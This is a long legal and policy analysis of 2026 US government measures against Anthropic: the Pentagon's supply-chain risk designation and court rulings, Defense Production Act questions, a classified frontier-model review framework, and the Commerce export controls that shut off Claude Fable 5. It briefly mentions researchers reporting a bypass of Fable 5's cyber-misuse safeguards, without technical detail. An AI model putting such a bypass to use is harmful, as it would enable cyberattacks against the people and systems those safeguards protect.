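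Anthropic gave a separate reason for each limit. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also thought that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address, so a requirement that use be lawful would be a weak safeguard. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the military move to another supplier.

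In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects, however, to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses. Nobody in the litigation disputes that the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude, so the courts had to decide whether it could go further.

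### Whether the Defense Production Act reaches a model

A priority order would have done little for the Pentagon, because the military already had Claude and wanted different terms. Rozenshtein, who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, distinguishes a demand for the existing model without its contractual limits from a demand to retrain it.

The government's case is stronger if it does not demand changes to the model itself. It could argue that Claude without the usage policy is the same product, with the same weights and abilities, sold on different terms. Lin's later findings support this argument, since Anthropic could not enforce the two limits technically and dropping them would not change the software. Anthropic would answer that its usage policy is part of the service and that it sells no version without those limits. It could also point to the rule that lets a supplier refuse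 a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, although the Commerce Department can override that rule.

The government could avoid the rule by using its allocation power, which lets the president distribute services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither side has "a slam dunk", and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation clause favours the government. But officials may use the allocation power only when priority orders are not enough and, on the Congressional Research Service's strict reading, only for something scarce and essential. Either condition would be hard to meet because Hegseth had told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers.

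Dropping the contractual limits might not give the Pentagon everything it wanted, because Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse certain requests. The government would have to order retraining to remove those refusals, and its legal position on that is weaker. Lin found that Anthropic cannot update Claude the way companies update ordinary software, and has to train a new model to replace the old one. A retrained Claude therefore looks like a new product, which the Act does not clearly require a company to make.

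The text of the Defense Production Act gives the government some support, because its definition of services includes the development of critical technology, and officials could describe retraining that way. A court might still apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that an old or vague law gives the executive vast power. The Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The doctrine applies less clearly to the Defense Production Act, because Congress plainly meant the Act to let presidents direct industry, so the dispute would be over how far that power extends.

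Rozenshtein compares forced retraining with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one case, a magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, saying the government wanted a power that Congress had chosen not to give it. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. The Defense Production Act expressly allows compulsion, so the government would start from a stronger position than the FBI did.

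The free speech question is the least settled. If choosing how a model responds is like editing a newspaper, an order to remove Anthropic's safeguards would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognised that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. No court has ruled on whether that protection covers an order to retrain a model.

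If Hegseth had issued an order, Anthropic would probably have complied under protest, because defying one can be a crime, and within days asked a court to block it temporarily. Rozenshtein suspected that the uncertainty was partly intentional, since a credible threat can change a company's behaviour without any ruling. The threat did not change Anthropic's behaviour, and Hegseth turned to a different law.

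### The two supply-chain laws

The Pentagon based the designation on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and section 4713 of title 41. The two statutes overlap, but the difference between them decided the litigation.

Congress drafted section 3252 in 2010 out of concern that a global technology industry left military systems open to attack. The section lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier when there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or commanding troops. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 describe the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements.

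Section 3252 does not let the secretary bar a company from other government agencies, or forbid defence contractors to deal with it in work unrelated to those sensitive systems. Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" therefore had no legal basis, as the government conceded in court. By then, the ban had led law firms to advise defence contractors to reconsider their links with Anthropic, and more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with their worries. One partner had dropped Claude for a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that full enforcement would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

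Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage, extract data from or "otherwise manipulate" the technology an agency buys. An agency can use it to exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts. Unlike section 3252, it requires the agency to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, except in urgent cases.

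| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, 25 September 2026, by 2–1 |
| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force, rehearing request pending |

### What the courts decided

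Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. The California suit concerned section 3252 and the two social media posts. The suit over section 4713 went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress requires challenges under that statute to start there. On 26 March Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures challenged in California, but made clear that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

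The D.C. Circuit took the opposite course on 8 April, leaving the designation in place but agreeing to hear the case quickly. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order. ("Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) The United States was then at war with Iran. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control over how the military obtains AI in wartime.

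Lin ruled on 27 August, in her final decision, that a company does not become an adversary by insisting openly on contract terms, because section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage. Hegseth had also failed to explain to Congress, as the law requires, which milder measures he had considered. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use, the main danger described in Michael's memo. It also accepted that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other opaque AI model.

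Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements, and had violated the company's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she ruled for a few agencies that had taken no part in the ban or had taken only interim steps.

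On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation. According to *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by Steptoe, a law firm that advises government contractors, the majority required only that Hegseth's judgement be reasonable. It resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It found that Claude's refusals at the health agency and Anthropic's reported objection to a possible military operation were enough to make it reasonable to fear a refusal in combat. It also held that a supplier could be a risk under section 4713 without a bad motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute required malicious intent.

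The majority also relied on Anthropic's control over training, which could in theory let the company supply altered versions of the model later, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had answered a similar argument by noting that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

The rulings conflict on motive but not on the statutes, since the majority accepted that section 3252 might require hostility where section 4713 did not. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the majority's view that the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had no connection with its advocacy on AI safety. In support of that view, Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without losing any Pentagon business, and the trouble began when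 it rejected the new terms. But Michael's memo lists the company's conduct in the press among the reasons the risk had grown, and Lin found that the record did not mention a supply-chain risk until the dispute had become public. Hegseth could have been reacting to both the refusal and the public advocacy, but the memo is hard to reconcile with "no connection".

The courts also differed on whether a hearing would have helped. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required steps but called the error harmless, because Anthropic's response would not have changed the decision. Lin thought notice would have let Anthropic correct a basic misunderstanding about how its models work. She had relied partly on an August D.C. Circuit ruling that the Pentagon owed the Chinese sensor maker Hesai notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a Chinese military company.

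### Where the case stands

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. Its petition argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim seems inconsistent with the advice law firms are giving their clients. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that agencies could now use section 4713 against any domestic supplier whose restrictions interfere with their operations.

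In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts, but Lin's injunction protects Anthropic from the wider measures. The government had appealed against her first, temporary order in April, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Contractors have received conflicting advice. Mondaq says they need not remove Claude unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing, while the National Law Review advises them to treat the designation as an active compliance requirement. Cautious contractors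 may drop Claude without being ordered to, which would give the Pentagon some of the effect of the wider ban that Lin struck down.

The label has not ruined Anthropic, whose shares began trading on 19 November at a price that valued the company at almost $2 trillion. That valuation is little evidence of what the original measures would have done, because Lin had by then blocked the broadest of them for nearly eight months.

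### Indispensable and a risk at the same time

On 24 February Hegseth threatened to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Lin thought this contradiction showed that the security concern was not genuine, and the government's later conduct supported her view. Trump and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using a product that Hegseth had called a risk. The military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. All this happened before the government's June order shutting off Claude Fable 5.

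The government can reasonably answer, at least in part, that a supplier can be both essential and a risk. An army that depends on a product it does not control is more vulnerable to that supplier than to one it could easily replace. A hospital might likewise call its only oxygen supplier both essential and a risk without suspecting it of ill intent. The two labels can be consistent under the D.C. Circuit's reading of section 4713, which does not require a hostile motive.

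Section 3252 requires a fear of sabotage, and it is hard to believe that officials feared sabotage by Anthropic while they were close to signing a new contract with it. Michael said in May that Mythos was a separate matter because of its ability to find and fix security flaws, and in November that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". These statements explain why the government might want one Anthropic product and not another, but not why it would trust either if it feared sabotage by the company.

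### What employees did and what they risked

Some employees of rival companies backed Anthropic. In California, 38 people working at major AI companies filed a brief arguing that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" about AI's dangers. On 13 March, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. OpenAI had taken on Pentagon business two weeks earlier.

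These briefs are evidence that some staff were willing to speak and feared that others would not, but they cannot show how many kept quiet. In the California case, Anthropic had to prove, among other things, that the government's measures would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and the government did not dispute that they would. Anthropic did not have to prove that anyone actually fell silent. Unlike the plaintiffs in *Laird v. Tatum*, it also had a concrete injury, because it had lost the right to compete for government work.

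Anthropic is the only plaintiff in both cases, so neither court had to decide whether anyone had punished an individual employee. A victory for the company would not protect an OpenAI engineer whose manager disciplined her for signing a brief, because the First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. California, where many AI companies are based, forbids employers from controlling their employees' political activities. That law might cover signing a brief like this one, but employees in many other states have no equivalent protection.

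The incident most likely to discourage employees began when an Anthropic executive, whom the Pentagon has not named, asked a software company that supplies the Pentagon about Claude's use in a military operation. It is unclear from the record whether the concern was technical, moral or legal. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. Michael nevertheless cited the question in his memo as a reason to treat Anthropic as a threat.

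An employee at another AI supplier could reasonably conclude that asking a contractor how the military is using a model may cost her employer its contracts. People often first discover that something is wrong by asking such questions, well before anyone files a formal complaint. If companies respond by sending every question through their lawyers, people will discover some problems later or not at all.

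The government also used Amodei's leaked staff memo in court. Lin gave it little weight because it appeared in the press only after Hegseth had signed the designation. Executives elsewhere may still become more guarded when explaining disputes with the government to their employees, who would then know less about what they were being asked to support.

A strike at Anthropic would not have stopped the military from using Claude, because the Pentagon's installed copies run without the company's help. It would have delayed repairs and new versions. Staff would have much more power over an order to retrain Claude. Priority orders do not cover employment contracts, so the government could order the company to do the work but not a particular researcher. If enough of the people who know how to train the model refused or resigned, Anthropic might be unable to comply. A company that tried to comply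 but failed for lack of staff would also have a good defence, since only a wilful violation is a crime.

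## The order that shut off Claude Fable 5, and the "covered frontier model" label

On 2 June 2026, while Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon's designation in court, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which lets the government label an AI model a "covered frontier model" if its hacking abilities pass a classified threshold. The label alone imposes no duty on anyone. Ten days later the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export control, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

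### What the executive order set up

The Federal Register published the order's full text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests of a model's cyber abilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model counts as covered. The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials. The Commerce Department advises on the design of the process, but the order does not name it as a participant in that decision.

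The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered, and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The public may wait longer than 30 days because the partners get access first.

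An earlier draft allowed 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. Trump withheld the draft in May. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House's AI adviser until March, reportedly dropped his opposition once the period shrank to 30 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

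Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading section 3 as authority for a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models. The clause protects developers less than it seems to, because it limits only section 3, and section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. Section 5 also prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. Section 3(c) therefore did not stop the Commerce Department from using export law, and it gave Anthropic no grounds to sue.

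The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define "covered frontier model", that major developers could decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding details of the most capable models would also attract hackers. The Brennan Center adds that CISA has lost a third of its staff. If testers and a developer still disagree after 30 days, the developer can apparently release the model anyway, though it might expect the government to retaliate.

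### A framework the public cannot read

Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. The Croatian news site tportal, relaying an Axios report in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Only developers and researchers who need the coverage criteria and testing method receive them. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish the unclassified parts.

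People familiar with the matter told Politico that the reviews would cover only top-tier American models and exempt cheaper software. In September a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read it, since the preview largely left out open-source developers. Small developers cannot easily plan a release around a threshold they have never seen. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), the framework was still secret on 10 September. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether it would stop developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

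Some of the secrecy has a reasonable defence. The Semafor column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so officials have little to hide. It says the framework mainly gives the government a head start on new hacking abilities, which the government would want to keep private. That justifies classifying the test questions, because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train for the test. It is a weaker reason to hide which companies must expect a review or how they can contest the result.

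### Why critics call it licensing

Critics say the framework is voluntary only in name, because a developer that declines to take part can expect trouble. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on 26 June by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, describes the order as a "de facto involuntary" preapproval system. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches the same conclusion.

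Their best evidence after Anthropic's shutdown is OpenAI's next release. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch but changed its plan at the government's request. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the approvals were "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to the payments news site PYMNTS.

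Jeffrey Kessler later made the link himself at a House hearing in July. He heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. When a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that developers were now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model if they skipped the voluntary process, S&P Global (2026) reported.

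Courts would probably be quick to stop a general permit system that had no plausible basis in statute, as Just Security, an online law journal, argued in June. But Commerce acted under an existing statute and against one company at a time, which is harder to challenge as a system. The few American companies at the frontier are in effect subject to licensing, although nobody has publicly tested what happens to a developer that refuses a review. An ordinary licensing system would at least give them published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal.

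### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model anywhere in the world, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. The letter also raised the prospect of criminal charges, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal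 Charges Over AI Models*.

Lutnick had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it did so because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The software developer Simon Willison ran a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, and he recorded the first failure at 9:59 p.m., a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic's older models kept working.

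By then two departments had restricted Anthropic for nearly opposite reasons. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the Pentagon had blacklisted the company as too dangerous for the government's own use, and Commerce had put it under licensing as too dangerous for foreigners.

### The dispute over the reason

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had reported a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the letter did not detail the national security concern, and officials described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic tested the report and concluded that several less capable models, including some from competitors, could do the same things without any bypass. It called the finding a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

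Kessler told the House that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" when asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He would not confirm or deny that report. He said the government had evaluated the risk of spreading the model, and that the technical assessment was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

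Anthropic's account is much the fuller one, but Anthropic also has the most to lose from an admission. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer, finds the government's case persuasive. It argues that if officials thought a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument afterwards. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, also backed the administration, according to Steptoe. A group of security experts led by Alex Stamos protested that the order had taken the best models away from the people defending computer systems.

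The argument for shutting the model off first is strongest in the opening days, when officials could not yet know how serious the weakness was. It weakens with each week of shutdown, particularly if Anthropic is right that other models on the market, which Lutnick's order did not cover, had the same abilities.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members questioned Lutnick about this in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. They asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, whether it had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily, and who would decide when access could resume.

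### Partial release and the terms of return

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, allowing the release of Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions named in an annex. The letter, quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), left the controls on Fable 5 unchanged. Semafor had earlier reported American concern that Mythos had reached partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", a phrase he did not explain.

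The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had trained an additional safeguard that, by the company's own measurement, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The safeguard also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also made commitments to the government. It will give officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in security-related areas, assign staff to work with government testers, notify officials of serious weaknesses, and set aside a significant amount of compute for government testing and research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Even so, Commerce obtained much of what the executive order asks developers to volunteer, and the compute commitment goes beyond what the order asks. Anthropic still says it wants the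 government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with a transparent process.

### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch require licences for civilian goods, software and technology that could harm national security in the wrong hands. BIS publishes most of its controls as lists, such as the control numbers for AI chips. Under Part 744 of its regulations, BIS can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that a particular transaction now needs a licence. The company gets no hearing first, and the letter can stay confidential.

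An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments for review. Kessler said an "is informed" letter does not need their sign-off, and that this one had no interagency review. The penalties are also much heavier than under the Defense Production Act, with a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. The statute exempts BIS from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies, so a company has to argue that BIS broke the Constitution or acted entirely outside its powers.

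Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis of Lutnick's letter novel and uncertain. Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a defined group of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the order required a licence for every foreign national. He also cited the power to set interim controls on emerging technology. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps attached to that power, and Kessler's testimony suggests that it had not.

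A harder question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Someone who queries Fable 5 receives an answer but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS has generally considered renting out computing power a service outside its rules, and it explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not amount to releasing it.

The government could answer that, with enough of a model's outputs, a skilled developer can work out the technology behind it. In distillation, a company asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay replies with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but BIS does not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an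 export.

Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower argument, that particular answers could be controlled technology if they contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Lutnick's letter instead applied to the models as a whole, regardless of what a user asked for. Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for software that a company has already distributed widely.

Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that cloud access to a model is not a release of technology. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and courts generally dismiss a challenge to a measure that no longer exists unless the government seems likely to repeat it.

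### Foreign staff and their employer's own product

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a US permanent resident or a person with refugee status or asylum. The rule therefore applies to an engineer on a work visa but not to a colleague with a green card who does the same job.

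Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. The partial release of 26 June let them use Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. Read literally, it gave them access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, four days before Fable 5.

| Who | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| US citizens and permanent residents | No licence needed | No licence needed |
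| Anthropic staff on work visas | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| Visa-holding staff of the approved institutions | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for Fable 5 only |
| Other foreign nationals, anywhere | Licence needed for both models | Licence needed for both models |

The table describes the legal position. Anthropic's shutdown meant that the public had neither model, whatever their passport.

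The deemed export argument is weak for customers, who only see answers, but much stronger for the people who build the model. An engineer who works directly with the weights has access to the technology itself. If BIS wrote a narrower order that could survive in court, it might well exempt foreign customers but still bar foreign engineers.

Employment law would not help those engineers much. Federal law bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship, but it protects citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum, not most visa holders. It also allows discrimination that another law requires. Singling out one nationality could still violate a separate ban on national-origin discrimination.

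Customers have the same problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* warns that a firm could commit a deemed export if a foreign employee or contractor used a controlled model through an internal tool that passes requests to it. Steptoe points out that a global company might have to sort its staff by citizenship instead of by role. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the deemed export part of the order "just absurd".

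The order could also have affected disputes inside Anthropic. In the month before the launch, the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. Any visa holders among them needed a licence from Commerce to use Fable 5 while it was under repair. Without one, an employee who believed that management was playing down the weakness could not run the model to check. If a colleague gave her the test results, that might also have counted as an export. The classified benchmark separately limits whom an employee may tell.

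Lutnick's order restricted what Anthropic could release but did not compel anyone to work, so it did not affect the right to strike. A refusal to work would have been unusually powerful because the models' return depended on engineers building a new safeguard. But the visa holders were poorly placed to use that leverage, because a worker on the most common skilled-worker visa who loses their job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. Anthropic's account mentions no protest or complaint by staff, though a company would be unlikely to publicize one.

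### How emergency economic powers differ

The government could have tried the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which depends on a declared emergency. After an earlier export statute lapsed in 2001, presidents used IEEPA emergencies to keep the export regulations in force until Congress passed the 2018 act, which does not expire.

IEEPA is broader than export law in that it covers transactions as well as exports, including dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, so the government does not have to show that anything left the country. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud services. A ban on selling model access to foreigners therefore looks easier to defend under IEEPA than under export law.

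But IEEPA, unlike the export statute, is limited by the Berman Amendment, which forbids the president to use it to regulate the exchange of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. According to the Harvard essay, a model and its answers arguably qualify, and Legion Legaltech raised the point in its lawsuit. There is some precedent, since in 2020 two federal judges blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because the app carries such material. But an answer that a machine writes on request is less obviously like a book than a user's video is, so a court could rule either way.

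IEEPA also has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. An existing 2019 emergency declaration covers threats to American communications technology, but it was written with imports from foreign adversaries in mind and is a poor fit for the export of an American model.

Courts have recently read the act more narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs. Three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, and the other three thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. The ruling gives an AI company little protection, because the act expressly grants the power to block and prohibit transactions. But it suggests that the justices would closely scrutinize a president's use of IEEPA for a purpose the act does not mention, such as requiring permits for domestic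 software.

*Smith v. Trump* (2025), a smaller case, is closer to the position of individual workers. Two American human rights advocates had stopped helping the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court because an IEEPA order exposed them to penalties. A federal judge in Maine barred the government from enforcing the order against them, finding that it probably restricted more speech than necessary. They could sue, unlike the plaintiffs in *Laird v. Tatum*, because the order threatened them with punishment for specific things they wanted to do.

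### The November rule on remote access to chips

On 16 November BIS applied export controls to hardware that foreigners use remotely. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) describes how Chinese companies could apparently rent advanced chips abroad that US rules stopped them from buying, and how imports of the chips into Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose sharply.

The interim rule targets these rentals through a new section of the regulations, 744.24. Whether a supplier needs a licence depends on how much computing power it knows a foreign data centre will give companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The limit is 12 million points of "total processing performance", the measure BIS uses for chips. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard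 USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

If a data centre in Norway rents 500 H100s to a company with a Chinese parent, the total is about 8 million points and the rule does not apply. If the customer then rents another 300 at a second site that shares workloads with the first, BIS adds the two sites together. The total reaches about 12.8 million, and the operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) confirms that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule in this way when their use changes.

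Operators that already exceed the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The main exception is for computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop.

The legal question resembles the one about Fable 5, but BIS has a stronger case here because nobody doubts its power over the chips themselves. It is harder to justify treating a new customer as a "transfer" of hardware that stays in its rack. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that providing computing capacity fell outside its rules. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it this authority, but Congress has not passed it. That support weakens the argument that BIS already had the authority.

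BIS nevertheless says that a 2023 rule already barred some of these rentals, and urges companies that broke it to come forward. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's statements about past deployments contestable. If courts accept that renting out a chip can fall under export rules, the government will find it easier to argue the same about renting out a model.

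Unlike Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, the rule is public, and anyone can comment on it until 19 January 2027. The process was still unusual in that BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that officials disagreed about issuing it. The rule also gives BIS a new power to send "is informed" letters to individual companies about chips.

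Section 744.24 looks at where the customer's company has its headquarters, so a Chinese engineer at an American firm can go on using a data centre abroad that her firm's Chinese competitors cannot. The duty to get a licence depends on "knowledge", which BIS will presume if a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers. An employee who tells her manager that a customer is a front for a Chinese company therefore gives the operator knowledge that it cannot easily deny. A careful operator would want that report early, but one that depends on such customers has a reason to discourage it.

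## The Samsung strike of May 2026 and South Korea's power to suspend it

South Korea's labour minister can suspend a strike for 30 days under a power called emergency adjustment, and the process can end with a public commission imposing terms on both sides. This power applies directly to workers, whereas the American powers used or threatened against Nvidia and Anthropic apply to companies and mostly affect staff indirectly. In May 2026 the government threatened to use emergency adjustment at Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, days before a planned 18-day strike. The union called off the strike about 90 minutes before the deadline, and the minister never used the power.

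### What the workers wanted

The dispute began with a 2025 pay deal at Samsung's rival SK Hynix, which agreed to put 10 percent of its annual operating profit into staff bonuses for ten years, with no cap on individual payouts. Samsung capped bonuses at 50 percent of annual salary. As demand for AI memory pushed up SK Hynix's payouts, Samsung's largest union grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). That was more than half of Samsung's 130,000 employees in South Korea.

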